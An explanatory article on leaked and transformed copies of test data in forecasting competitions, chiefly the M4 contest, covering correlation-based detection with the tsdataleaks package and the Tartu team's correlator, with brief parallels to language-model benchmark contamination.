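# Transformed copies of test data in forecasting competitions and AI benchmarks, and what verbatim-overlap checks miss

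## How test data can end up in training data

Forecasting competitions and AI benchmarks both test a method on material that should be new to it. In a forecasting competition, the organisers publish the earlier part of many time series (measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales) and withhold the latest part for scoring. In an AI benchmark, evaluators ask a trained model a fixed set of questions and count the correct answers. Neither test measures performance on new material if the answers were in the method's training data.

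Altered copies of test data are harder to find than exact duplicates, which a computer can search for. A series multiplied by ten or an exam question translated into Portuguese no longer matches the original character for character, but it can still reveal the answer.

### How a forecasting competition runs

The best-known contests are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis. The first, in 1981, had seven participants, whom Makridakis invited by telephone or post. The fifth, in 2020, drew 8,229 participants from 101 countries, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021).

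M4, the fourth, followed the usual design. According to Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, the organisers drew 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000 on 28 December 2017. Competitors received the earlier part of each series, the training period, and had to forecast the values that came next, the test period, which the organisers withheld. According to the organisers' account in the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, the contest closed on 31 May 2018 and the test data came out on 4 July.

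Forecasters call the number of future values the horizon and write it h. In M4 it depended on how often the series had a new value. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, give the dimensions:

| Frequency | Number of series | Horizon h | Shortest training period | Longest training period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 | 835 |
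| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 | 866 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 | 2,794 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 | 2,597 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 | 9,919 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 | 960 |

Competitors can't see the test period, so they hold out the last h values of the training period, forecast those, and keep whichever method does best. Castle and colleagues, who entered M4, worked this way. Kaggle, an online platform for data-science contests, also shows entrants their scores on a public leaderboard during the contest. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) explains that a method can end up tuned to that leaderboard, so Kaggle decides the final ranking on a separate set of unseen data.

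The M4 organisers also disguised the data. They removed anything that pointed to the original series and added constants to bring the lowest value up to 10, because error measures are unstable near zero. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Häußer, 2026) describes both steps. The organisers also withheld the dates during the contest. Makridakis and colleagues justify this by arguing that timestamps could have leaked the actual future values. For example, a competitor who can tell that a series is a country's exports up to a certain month can look up the following months.

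Hiding the dates, however, also hides overlaps between series. Castle and colleagues point out that the series cover unknown and differing periods, so some may run later than others. If one series stops in 2010 and a closely related one continues to 2015, the second one's training period covers the first one's test period, and no competitor can tell. Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition*, disagree with Makridakis and colleagues and want organisers to publish the dates so that entrants can avoid such overlaps. However, publishing the dates would also help dishonest entrants look up the test values.

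A live competition avoids the dilemma because the test values do not exist yet when teams submit their forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run one, *The AI Weather Quest*, since 2025, and 42 teams entered in its first competitive year. Teams submit forecasts every week, and ECMWF later scores them for accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues regard leakage of future values as impossible in this design. However, organisers must collect data as it arrives and wait for the outcomes, which is why most contests still use historical data and withhold part of it for testing.

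### How the forecasts are scored

A made-up series has five values: 12, 15, 11, 18, 14. Competitors see the first three and must forecast the last two, so h is 2.

The simplest entry is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. Here it gives 11 and 11, and misses by 7 and 3, or 5 on average. Whether 5 is a large error depends on how much the series usually moves. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed, builds that in:

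MASE = (average absolute error in the test period) ÷ (average absolute change in the training period)

In the training period the series moved by 3 and then by 4, an average of 3.5, so the naive forecast has a MASE of 5 ÷ 3.5, about 1.43. For seasonal data, the denominator uses the difference between each value and the one a full season earlier, such as twelve months earlier. Hyndman and Koehler interpret a MASE of 2 to mean that the errors are about twice as large as those of one-step naive forecasts in the training period. A MASE above 1 doesn't necessarily mean a forecast is poor, because forecasting several steps ahead is harder than forecasting one step ahead.

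M4 used a second measure too, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). With y for the true value and ŷ for the forecast, it is

sMAPE = average over the test period of 200 × |y − ŷ| ÷ (|y| + |ŷ|)

For the naive forecast above, this comes to about 36%. Despite its name, the measure is not quite symmetric. Castle and colleagues show that it gives a smaller error to a forecast that is too high than to one that is too low by the same amount. If the true value is 10, a forecast of 12 has an error of 18% and a forecast of 8 has an error of 22%.

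To rank the entries, the organisers combined the two into the overall weighted average (OWA):

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE ÷ sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE ÷ MASE of Naive2)

Naive2 is the naive forecast, adjusted for seasonal patterns when a statistical test finds them. An OWA below 1 means a method is more accurate than this baseline. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) gives an example. The method has a MASE of 1.63 against 1.91 for Naive2, a ratio of 0.85, and an sMAPE of 12.65% against 13.56%, a ratio of 0.93. Its OWA is the average of the two ratios, 0.89, so by this measure it is about 11% more accurate than Naive2.

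sMAPE and MASE respond differently to changes in the data. Multiplying a series and its forecasts by ten changes neither measure. Adding a constant to both changes sMAPE but not MASE, as Castle and colleagues note. With 100 added to every value of the example series, the naive forecast still misses by 7 and 3, but its sMAPE drops from 36% to 4.4%.

### How a language-model benchmark runs

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from a very large body of text. A benchmark tests the model on a list of tasks with an answer key. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, multiple-choice exam questions, or programming exercises with automatic tests. The evaluator gives the model each task, a program or a second model compares the response with the key, and the score is usually the share of correct answers.

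The organiser of a forecasting competition controls both the training data and the test data, because the test period is cut from the same series that the organiser publishes. A benchmark's creator controls only the test data, while the model's developer assembles the training data, much of which typically comes from programs that copy web pages in bulk.

Benchmark items can reach those pages without anyone intending to cheat. Many questions come from exams, textbooks or puzzle sites that were on the web before the benchmark existed. Authors then publish the benchmark so that others can use it. Users put it in their code repositories, discuss individual questions on forums, print worked solutions in papers and translate the whole set. Nobody can read through all the collected text to find these items.

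Contamination gets worse the longer test data has been public. A benchmark that was new to one model may appear many times in the training data of the next. In forecasting, the answers to M4 have been public since July 2018, so a model trained since then may have learned from them.

### Leakage, contamination and transformed copies

The general term for this problem is leakage, which Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define as the introduction of information about the target of a prediction that the modeller should not legitimately have. They wrote after controversies over two public contests, the INFORMS 2010 Data Mining Challenge and the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge. The winners of the second had identified some of the people in the contest's anonymised network, so removing names is a weak defence against leakage. Kaufman and colleagues considered earlier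 accounts of leakage too narrow for data whose observations depend on one another, as they do in time series. They recommend keeping the data a model learns from strictly separate from what it has to predict.

Leakage also occurs outside contests, in published research that uses machine learning. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* sorts these cases into eight types. The first is the lack of a clean separation between training and test data.

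In a forecasting competition, leakage means that the published training periods contain test values before the organisers release them. Talagala (2024) explains in *tsdataleaks* that an entrant can exploit the leak to top the ranking with a model that looks highly accurate in the contest but fails on any other data. In AI evaluation, the usual term is contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test items or altered versions of them.

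The definition of Kaufman and colleagues depends heavily on what "legitimately" means. In forecasting the meaning is fairly clear, since nobody could have known later values at the end of the training period. Language models have no such dividing line. A pupil can practise on similar exercises without cheating, but not on the exam paper itself. Training material can resemble a test to any degree between these two cases, and where practice becomes contamination is a matter of judgement.

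A transformed copy is an altered copy of test data that still gives information about the answer. For time series, Talagala lists four ways to make such copies: joining randomly chosen blocks of existing series into a new one, changing the scale, repeating a pattern, and adding random noise. Disguising the M4 data could also produce them. If two stretches of the same source series have different minimums, both under 10, raising each minimum to 10 adds a different constant to each stretch.

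Go back to the series 12, 15, 11, 18, 14, with its last two values hidden. Suppose that the training period of another series in the same contest contains

120, 150, 110, 180, 140

Suppose a test series starts 12, 15, 11, and competitors must forecast the next two values, 18 and 14. If the training data contains the same series multiplied by ten (120, 150, 110, 180, 140), a search for the original numbers finds nothing. A competitor who notices the scaling can divide 180 and 140 by ten and get a perfect forecast, with an overall weighted average (OWA) error of 0. Adding noise to the copy barely helps. If it reads 121, 149, 111, 178, 141, the same division gives 17.8 and 14.1, and the OWA relative to the naive forecast is still only about 0.03. A copy that ended after 110 would not reveal the hidden values.

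Now a question from an imaginary benchmark:

*A shop sells pencils at three for two euros. How much do twelve pencils cost?*

And a passage from an imaginary web page:

*Lena buys a dozen pencils and pays two euros for every three. What is her bill? Eight euros.*

The longest run of words the two texts share is "two euros", but training on the second text still exposes a model to both the problem and its solution.

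Anyone building a check for copies must decide which differences to ignore. A search for the exact numbers ignores none, so it misses the series multiplied by ten. Correlation, which measures how closely two segments follow a straight-line relation, finds that copy because it ignores the multiplier and any added constant. But it also matches 1, 2, 3 with 50, 60, 70 and with every other steadily rising line, even when the lines are unrelated. Checks for copied text involve the same choice. A search for shared runs of words finds a question quoted in the middle of a long page but misses the problem about Lena's pencils. A comparison by meaning may well catch that problem, but also many other shopping problems from which a model could fairly learn to multiply. For each kind of check, we therefore need to know which copies it finds and how much the ones it misses would help a competitor or a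 model.

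## Finding joined, rescaled and noisy copies in time series

Talagala's tsdataleaks is a free package for R, a programming language for statistics. It uses correlation to search the training periods of a competition's series for stretches that may reveal another series' test values. Talagala offers it both to entrants and to organisers who want to remove leaks before they publish their data.

### Four ways to make a copy

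The first of Talagala's four routes is joining blocks of existing series. In Talagala's illustration, the last part of series A also appears in the middle of series B. The shared stretch begins in A's training period and continues through its test period, but all of it lies in B's training period. An entrant who recognises the beginning of the stretch in B can read on to find A's test values. A and B differ as wholes, so the search has to compare short stretches.

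A scale shift multiplies a series by a constant, adds a constant, or does both. It can happen innocently, for example when a statistical office converts sales from francs to euros or resets an index to 100. Multiplication or addition alone is easy to undo, because adding a constant preserves the differences between consecutive values and multiplying preserves their ratios. When both are applied, neither the differences nor the ratios match the original.

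When a pattern repeats, the original and the copy are in the same series. In the conference slides *A Tool to Detect Potential Data Leaks in Forecasting Competitions*, Talagala simulates such a series with thirteen random values, one further random value, and then the first seven of the thirteen again. The last six values match the second to seventh, so the next value may match the eighth.

This is less clearly leakage. A shop that sells most of its toys in December each year also has a repeating pattern, and using that pattern is ordinary forecasting. A series' own past is legitimate information in Kaufman and colleagues' sense. A repeat is a leak only if whoever built the series pasted an old block into its future. The numbers alone may not be enough to tell a pasted block from a natural repeat.

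The fourth route is to add white noise, a sequence of independent random numbers with an average of zero and a constant spread. Every value changes by a different amount, so no single multiplication or addition restores the original. The noise also changes the values an entrant wants to copy, so someone who finds a noisy copy and undoes its scaling still has the noise as a forecast error.

### The search, step by step

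The search in tsdataleaks works as follows:

1. Take the last h values of one series' training period.
2. Compare them with the first h values of a series in the collection, and compute the Pearson correlation between the two segments.
3. Move one time step along and compute it again, so that the second comparison uses values 2 to h + 1. Continue to the end of that series, then go on to the next.
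4. Record the start and end of every window where the absolute value of the correlation reaches a chosen cutoff.
5. Do the same for the last h values of every other series.

Entrants search other series for the values just before the hidden test period, hoping that two series that match up to that point will continue to match.

Talagala demonstrates the search on three short series with h = 5. Series x has fifteen random values. Series y has ten other random values followed by the first five values of x. Series z has ten random values followed by the last six values of x. The search reports three matches:

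| Series to forecast | Where its last five values reappear | What follows there |
|---|---|---|
| x | z, values 12–16 | Nothing, z has ended |
| y | x, values 1–5 | Values 6–10 of x |
| z | x, values 11–15 | Nothing, x has ended |

An entrant can use only the match for y, by submitting values 6 to 10 of x as the forecast. Forecasting z the same way would require values 16 to 20 of x, which are not in the published data.

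A copy must continue for h values beyond the matched window to reveal a whole test period. But the package's source file *R/reason_dataleaks.R* (2024) labels a match "useful" if the other series has only one value after the window.

In a second simulation in Talagala's slides, h is 6 and the series to forecast ends with the first six values of a twelve-value block. The search finds those six values in four other places, and the package labels all four "useful". If the series continues to follow the block, only two of the places supply all six of the next values. A third supplies one, with 5 added to it, and the fourth supplies four correct values followed by unrelated random numbers.

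### Why correlation ignores scale

For two segments x and y of equal length, with means x̄ and ȳ, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator is large when the two segments are above their own means at the same times and below them at the same times. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1.

Now let y be a rescaled copy, y = ax + b. Its mean is ax̄ + b, so each deviation from the mean is

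y − ȳ = (ax + b) − (ax̄ + b) = a(x − x̄)

The constant b has dropped out. The numerator becomes a × Σ(x − x̄)² and the denominator becomes |a| × Σ(x − x̄)², so the correlation is a ÷ |a|, which is 1 if a is positive and −1 if a is negative. The same cancellation applies to segments that are not copies of each other, so rescaling one of them does not change the size of r, and reverses its sign only if a is negative.

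The package uses the absolute value of r for this reason. One test case in Talagala's documentation contains a copy with every sign reversed, and the search finds it with a correlation of −1.

A match only locates a possible copy. To get a forecast, an entrant fits a straight line between the two matched windows and applies it to the values that follow in the copy. Take the series 12, 15, 11 from the previous section and its noisy copy 121, 149, 111, 178, 141. The best-fitting line through the three known pairs multiplies the copy by about 0.106 and subtracts about 0.75. For 178 and 141, it gives 18.1 and 14.1, close to the true values of 18 and 14. Ingel and colleagues built part of their M4 entry on correlations between series.

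Researchers who look for recurring patterns in long recordings use an equivalent measure. They first subtract the mean of each window and divide by its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their mean. Then they compute the ordinary straight-line distance between the two windows. The formula for this distance in *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (2020) amounts to

distance = √[2ℓ(1 − r)]

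where ℓ is the window length.

A perfect match has a distance of zero. A copy with its signs reversed has the greatest possible distance, so a search for only the nearest windows would miss it.

The equivalence is useful because fast programs for this distance already exist. Directly comparing one segment of ℓ values with every window of a series of n values takes about n × ℓ multiplications. The algorithm in *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* uses a Fourier transform to reduce this to the order of n × log n. This saves nothing for windows of six values, but it can help with the 48-value windows of M4's hourly data. Talagala lists the amount of computation as a problem for future work and suggests reducing it by summarising each series with a few features.

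### How much noise a cutoff allows

Suppose the copy also contains noise e, so that y = ax + b + e, with a positive. Write s for the standard deviation of x and n for that of the noise. Because the noise is independent of x, it adds nothing on average to the way x and y vary together, and their covariance is as². It does add to the spread of the copy, whose standard deviation becomes √(a²s² + n²). The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

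r = as² ÷ [s × √(a²s² + n²)] = 1 ÷ √[1 + (n ÷ as)²]

The product *as* is the standard deviation of the rescaled copy before noise is added, and r depends only on the size of the noise relative to it. If x has a standard deviation of 3 and the copy is ten times as large, noise with a standard deviation of 1 is about 3% of the signal, and r is 0.9994. If the copy is a tenth of the original size, the same noise is more than three times the signal, and r falls to 0.29.

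Solving for the noise gives the most that each cutoff allows:

| Cutoff for r | Noise allowed, as a share of the copy's standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 0.9999 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 48% |

The cutoff allows less noise if the series to forecast is itself a noisy version of a common original. When both series have the same relative noise, r is 1 ÷ [1 + (n ÷ as)²], and a cutoff of 0.99 allows relative noise of about 10% in each.

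The default cutoff in tsdataleaks is 1, but the function that compares windows, in *R/corr.R* (2024), rounds each correlation to four decimal places before applying it. Correlations of about 0.99995 or higher therefore pass, which allows noise of up to about 1%. An exact cutoff of 1 would in theory exclude every noisy copy, but some rounding makes sense because computers store most decimals only approximately, and even a perfect copy can come out slightly below 1.

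In short windows, chance also affects whether a copy passes the cutoff, because the formula holds on average and six random numbers can happen to be small. For normally distributed noise and h = 6, the chance of passing the rounded cutoff is about 71% with 1% noise, 13% with 2% noise and about 0.5% with 5% noise. But a copy with 5% noise would still be an excellent forecast. The package misses the noisy copy of 12, 15, 11 above because its correlation with the original is 0.9999, even though the copy predicts both hidden values to within 0.15.

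Users can't fix this by lowering the cutoff, because the main function ignores the value they set. According to the code in *R/find_dataleaks.R* (2024), it accepts a cutoff but never passes it to the function that compares the windows, which uses its default of 1. A cutoff of 0.99 therefore returns the same matches as a cutoff of 1. The comparison function does use a lower cutoff when a user calls it directly, but it handles only one segment and one series at a time, so the user has to write the rest of the search. The fault is in version 2.1.1, from February 2024, which Talagala's package page still lists as current.

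None of the published examples would have exposed the fault. The package's reference manual, *Exploit Data Leakages in Time Series Forecasting Competitions* (Talagala, 2024), names white noise as a source of leaks, but all its examples use the default cutoff and none adds noise to a copy. The same is true of the paper, the slides and the online documentation. The formula shows that correlation can find noisy copies, but Talagala's examples test the package only on joined blocks, scale shifts and repeats.

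### Matches in the first M competition

Talagala also ran the search on real data, the 181 yearly series of the first M competition, with h = 6 and a cutoff of 1. It reported seven matches, and the package labelled three of them "useful". Talagala's documentation lists all seven:

| Series to forecast | Matching series and values | Relation between the windows | Do further values follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
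| YAB3 | YAM2, 14–19 | Identical | Yes |
| YAB4 | YAM1, 15–20 | Identical | Yes |
| YAG29 | YAC15, 6–11 | Linear (multiplied and shifted) | Yes |
| YAM28 | YAI21, 16–21 | Identical | No |
| YAI21 | YAM28, 16–21 | Identical | No |
| YAF17 | YAM6, 9–14 | Differ by about 5.4 throughout | No |
| YAM6 | YAF17, 16–21 | Differ by about 5.4 throughout | No |

The last four rows show two pairs of series. Each pair appears twice because the search matched each series to the other. In both pairs the two training periods end at the same point, so neither contains the other's test values. The pairs may still distort the ranking, because if YAM28 and YAI21 continue to match through their test periods, the competition scored the same forecasting problem twice.

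Talagala's slides print the values of YAB3 and YAM2 under the heading "Beware". The two are almost the same series, but the training period of YAM2 has three more values at the end. These are close to the first three test values of YAB3:

| Test value of YAB3 | True value | Value in YAM2's training period |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 476,087 | 476,008 |
| 2nd | 504,506 | 504,507 |
| 3rd | 666,222 | 666,224 |
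| 4th | 706,620 | Not available |
| 5th | 734,453 | Not available |
| 6th | 910,998 | Not available |

The other three values, with a small difference in the last, are in YAM2's own test period, which entrants could not see, so this "useful" match reveals only half of YAB3's test values. An entrant who copied those three values from YAM2 and then repeated the third would still miss by only about 59,000 on average, compared with about 143,000 for the naive forecast.

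The data set also dates the training values differently, from 1969 to 1987 in YAB3 and from 1972 to 1993 in YAM2, so the same number appears three years later in YAM2. Anyone who lined up the two series by date would compare the wrong values and miss the copy. Publishing the dates of each series, as Ingel and colleagues recommend, helps entrants avoid overlaps only if the dates are right. The fourth value is 32,580 in one series and 32,850 in the other, which looks like a typing error. This difference did not affect the search, which compares only the last six training values.

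The match between YAG29 and YAC15 is harder to judge. Six values on a straight line are weaker evidence than six identical six-digit numbers, because unrelated series can also be linearly related over a short stretch. The next values of YAC15 and the test values of YAG29 are now public, and comparing them would settle whether one series is a copy of the other.

### False matches

A correlation check matches unrelated straight lines, such as 1, 2, 3 and 50, 60, 70. Real series are rarely quite straight, but those with steady growth come close. Over six years, two series growing by 5% and 10% a year have a correlation of 0.9994, which passes a cutoff of 0.999. With growth of 5% and 6%, the correlation is about 0.99998, which the package rounds to 1 and reports as a match.

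A false match of this kind can still produce a good forecast. If both series keep growing steadily, the second predicts the first quite well, but no better than extending the trend would. Unlike a real copy, it wouldn't show the effect of a recession or a strike in the test period. An entrant could correlate year-to-year changes instead of values, which turns a straight line into a constant that no longer matches anything. However, this makes noisy copies harder to find, because the difference between two noisy values has twice the noise variance of one.

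Short windows also match by chance. Any two points lie on a straight line, so with h = 2 the correlation is always 1 or −1 as long as the values change. The example series in the previous section had a horizon of 2, and a search with that window would have flagged nearly everything. For longer windows of unrelated, normally distributed white noise, the chance of a match follows from the known distribution of r:

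| Window length | Chance of a match at a cutoff of 0.99 | Chance at 0.99995 (the package's cutoff after rounding) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Certain | Certain |
| 3 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 157 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 6 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 270 million |
| 8 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 3.2 trillion |

Even these small chances can produce many false matches in a full search. Each of M4's 23,000 yearly series has at least eight windows of six values, so a full search needs at least 4.2 billion comparisons. If every series were white noise, a cutoff of 0.99 would produce more than 600,000 false matches, and the package's rounded cutoff would produce about 16. Real yearly series have trends, so they would produce more false matches at either cutoff.

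Lowering the cutoff to catch noisy copies therefore produces many false matches in yearly data. It produces far fewer in monthly data, where the horizon was 18, because unrelated windows of white noise that long almost never match, even at a cutoff of 0.99. Two steady trends, however, still match at any length.

### Missed copies

Whether the search finds a copy also depends on where the blocks join. Suppose h is 6 and a copied block begins four values before the end of the training period. The last six values then include two from elsewhere, so they don't match the original, even though the block may continue through the whole test period. A window of four values would find the copy, but at a cutoff of 0.99 it would also match unrelated noise about 67 times as often as a window of six.

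If a join falls just after the matched window, the search reports a match whose following values are unrelated to the original series. In one example in Talagala's documentation, the last five values of series a reappear, with 8 added, near the start of series b. The package labels the match "useful" because more values follow in b, but those values are fresh random numbers unrelated to a. In the same example, the last five values of b match two earlier stretches that continue differently. The package labels both "useful", so an entrant would have to guess which one to follow.

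A correlation search finds no matching window for some copies. If the last h values of a series are all the same, their standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides by zero and the package drops the comparison. A shop that sold nothing for six months would have such a series. Correlation also fails when the copy has a different frequency. For example, adding up every three months of a monthly series gives a quarterly one, and the monthly version may continue past the end of the quarterly training period. A search would have to add up the monthly values first to find this overlap.

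Organisers can avoid several of these problems because they have the test values. They can search the training periods for the last h training values and the h test values together. For yearly data, this doubles the window from six values to twelve. At a cutoff of 0.99, unrelated white noise then matches about once in 1.3 billion comparisons instead of once in 6,700, which makes it practical to search for copies with noise of up to 14%. Organisers can also search for the test values alone, which finds a copied block even if the copy starts within the last few training values. They can also check whether a suspected copy continues into the test period, which entrants can't do.

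## What the copies were worth in the M4 competition

A team of 24 students and an instructor from the University of Tartu in Estonia came second on M4's daily data. Most of its gain over the naive forecast came from a program, called the correlator, that matched series with one another. Ingel and colleagues describe the correlator and use the test values that the organisers later published to work out how much it contributed.

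### How the correlator worked

M4 had 4,227 daily series with a horizon of 14 days. For each of them, the correlator went through these steps:

1. Take the last 14 values of the training period.
2. Compute their Pearson correlation with every run of 14 values in the daily data that has at least 14 more values after it. This includes earlier runs in the same series.
3. Pick the run with the highest correlation. If that correlation is below 0.9999, make no forecast.
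4. Rescale the 14 values that follow the match and use them as the forecast.
5. If the standard deviation of this forecast is more than 2.5 times that of the last 14 known values, discard it and try the next best match.

The rescaling in step 4 turns each value x that follows the match into

forecast = (x − mean of the match) × (standard deviation of the last 14 values ÷ standard deviation of the match) + mean of the last 14 values

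The search is close to the one in Talagala's package, but the correlator accepts a match only if enough values follow it to fill the whole test period. It also uses the correlation itself instead of its absolute value, so it misses copies with reversed signs.

The cutoff of 0.9999 is strict because runs of only 14 values can correlate closely by chance, especially in a large search. The median daily series has 2,940 values, according to Makridakis and colleagues, so the correlator had at least six million runs to compare with the end of each series.

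When it found no match, the team used the median of five other forecasts, which came from the naive method, an exponential smoothing model, two ARIMA models, and a method of the team's own. The team chose its methods and the correlator's settings by holding out the last 14 values of each training period. Without dates, the team could not tell whether a match came from an earlier or a later period.

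### How much it improved the forecasts

Without the correlator, the team's forecasts had an OWA of 0.995 on the daily data, hardly better than repeating the last known value. Adding the correlator lowered the OWA to 0.903. The whole improvement came from the 518 series it forecast, about 12% of the total, on which its OWA was 0.092.

The correlator's MASE on the 518 series was 0.183, so its forecasts for the next two weeks were off, on average, by less than a fifth of a typical daily change. Such accuracy is hard to explain unless the program was copying the answers, or values very close to them, from another series.

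The team submitted a weaker version, with an OWA of 0.930, because its program had two bugs. The first limited the correlator to series 1 to 2,138, probably because of a memory error, so it ignored the other half of the data. The second was in step 5, where the program compared the spread of the forecast with the spread of the matched run. This comparison meant little if the match came from a series on a different scale. Fixing only the first bug would have lowered the OWA to 0.908.

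Even with both bugs, the correlator determined where the team finished. On the daily data, the team's five models alone scored 0.995, which was less accurate than the organisers' simple benchmark, the average of three exponential smoothing forecasts, at 0.979. Ingel and colleagues also found that leaving out one of the two ARIMA models would have improved the five-model score to 0.980. The correlator without bugs gained about six times as much as that modelling change.

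The gains were uneven across subjects. On macroeconomic series the OWA fell from 1.020 to 0.776, and on demographic series from 0.999 to 0.814. On financial series it fell only from 0.987 to 0.939, and on industry series it barely changed (1.008 to 1.007). This suggests the copies came mainly from some of the collections behind M4, not from daily data in general.

### Looser cutoffs

After the contest, the team reran the corrected program with lower cutoffs:

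| Cutoff | Series with a correlator forecast | OWA on those series | OWA on all daily series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 518 (12.3%) | 0.092 | 0.903 |
| 0.999 | 794 (18.8%) | 0.101 | 0.863 |
| 0.99 | 1,772 (41.9%) | 0.709 | 0.876 |

Lowering the cutoff to 0.999 added 276 series. The averages that Ingel and colleagues report imply a MASE of about 0.27 on these series, so most of them must also have had real copies that the stricter cutoff missed. Lowering the cutoff to 0.99 added another 978 series, with an average MASE of about 3.7. The OWA on all daily series rose again, so on these 978 the correlator was on balance worse than the five models it replaced.

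Shared trends are a more likely cause of the bad matches than noise, because real daily series often rise or fall smoothly for two weeks. Noise alone cannot explain the matches, since two windows of 14 independent random numbers have a correlation of 0.99 or more only about once in 140 billion comparisons.

The limit on the standard deviation in step 5 turned out to be unnecessary. It made the correlator's own forecasts slightly more accurate, but at the 0.9999 cutoff it also rejected 48 series for which a copied forecast would still have beaten the five models on average. Without the limit, the OWA on all daily series would have been 0.891 at a cutoff of 0.9999 and 0.848 at 0.999. The 0.848 is the best result in the analysis, but the team found these settings using the test values. On the team's held-out data, the best settings were a cutoff of 0.9999 and a limit of 2.5, so the 0.903 they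 gave is a fairer estimate of what an entrant with a working program could have achieved at the time.

### The other frequencies

The team also ran the correlator on the rest of M4, with the original cutoff of 0.9999. It compared 14 values each time, except in the yearly data, where some series have only 13.

| Frequency | Series with a correlator forecast | Share of series | OWA on those series |
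|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 25 | 6.0% | 0.028 |
| Daily | 518 | 12.3% | 0.092 |
| Weekly | 7 | 1.9% | 0.360 |
| Monthly | 1,357 | 2.8% | 0.580 |
| Quarterly | 450 | 1.9% | 0.128 |
| Yearly | 178 | 0.8% | 0.444 |

Ingel and colleagues conclude that the similarities were easiest to exploit in the hourly and daily data. This is right in terms of shares, but the quarterly OWA of 0.128 on 450 series is nearly as good as the daily figure, and it is hard to see how ordinary forecasting could produce it. The monthly and yearly results look more like a mixture of real copies and unrelated series with similar trends.

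The correlator forecast 2,535 of the 100,000 series in total. Copies could therefore decide a place in the daily ranking, but they affected only about one in 40 of the series in the overall ranking, at least at this cutoff.

### Four kinds of match

A correlation over 14 days reveals little about how two series are related, so Ingel and colleagues searched the daily data again. They slid each series along every other series and along itself, and computed the correlation over the whole overlap at each position. For 1,083 series, the highest correlation was at least 0.995.

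Some of these high correlations were accidental, because lining up one very large jump in each of two unrelated series is enough to produce one. The team inspected the matches by hand and removed 79 such cases, which left 1,004, or almost a quarter of all daily series. Most of the overlaps were shorter than 1,000 days, but some ran to about 4,000.

The team sorted the matches into four types and tested how well each would have predicted the hidden values:

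| Type of match | Number | OWA of the resulting forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| A series with its own earlier part | 12 | 0.482 |
| Two series that each end like the other begins | 202 | 0.030 |
| Two series on the same dates | 23 | 0.202 |
| Two series on different dates | 767 | 0.166 |
| All | 1,004 | 0.144 |

Twelve of the matches were between a series and an earlier part of itself. A regular cycle could explain these, but some of the repeats are very long, as in series D36, and the team suspects that someone duplicated part of the data. Forecasts based on these matches were the least accurate.

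The 202 mutual matches form 101 pairs. Such a pair can arise if one series is a block P followed by a block Q and the other is Q followed by P, so that each series ends with the block that opens the other. Forecasts from these matches were almost perfect, with a MASE of 0.077.

The most obvious form of leakage occurs when two series match on the same dates and one continues for longer than the other. Series D45 and D46, for instance, match once they are rescaled to the same mean and standard deviation. Ingel and colleagues found only 23 such cases.

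Over three quarters of the matches link different dates. For example, D103 and D104 start on the same day according to the organisers' records, but they agree almost perfectly only after one of them is shifted. The team also found that cutting D149 into three large blocks and swapping the second and third gives almost exactly D148. A search that compares only whole series in their original order would miss this match, but a search for short runs can find each block separately.

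### Why matches with earlier dates worked so well

The organisers published the starting dates after the contest, and the repository *M4 methods* lists one for every series. Ingel and colleagues used these dates to check whether the correlator had copied values from the future. It had done so in 26% of the cases where it made a forecast.

The team then restricted the correlator to past values. At a cutoff of 0.9999, its OWA rose from 0.903 to 0.917, so it kept about 85% of its improvement over the five models' 0.995. At 0.999, its OWA rose from 0.863 to 0.895, and it kept about 76%. Going by the published dates, future values explain only a small part of its success.

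Real delays between series don't explain the evidence well. A retail price may move a week after the wholesale price, and using such a link is ordinary forecasting. But a delayed response is rarely so exact that a forecast for two weeks misses by less than a fifth of a day's movement, and no economic process swaps two long blocks of a series.

Ingel and colleagues instead blame faults in the data: duplicated stretches within a series, blocks in the wrong order, and wrong starting dates. In their discussion, they write that the evidence strongly suggests these faults alone explain the correlator's success with past values, and that the faults probably came from the databases M4 drew its series from. But in their conclusion, they write only that they cannot rule this out.

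The firmer version seems right for pairs like D148 and D149. It is less certain for the hundreds of other matches on different dates, because the team reports no comparison with the source databases.

If the starting dates are wrong, the 26% figure is also unreliable, because the team used those dates to separate past from future. For example, if D103 and D104 are the same series and one has the wrong date, a match that seems to come from the past may come from the same period or a later one. Such errors can happen, since the M1 series YAB3 and YAM2 in the previous section have the same values but dates three years apart. The true share of forecasts that used future values could therefore be well above 26%, and it can't be worked out from the published files alone.

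Which of these faults produced a given copy matters little for judging the contest. Even a match with the real past helped only because M4 happened to contain the same stretch of data twice. The team writes that the method has limited practical use because it depends on patterns that recur in different series at different times. A company forecasting its own sales would rarely have next month's figures in another series.

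### What the organisers said and changed

The Tartu team kept its second place. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) introduce the journal issue in which the organisers and leading entrants published their results. In that introduction, *The M4 competition*, they credit the team's daily forecasts to five statistical models and "a simple observation" that some of the daily data are highly correlated. They don't mention leakage or faulty data, although the team's own article in the same issue discusses both.

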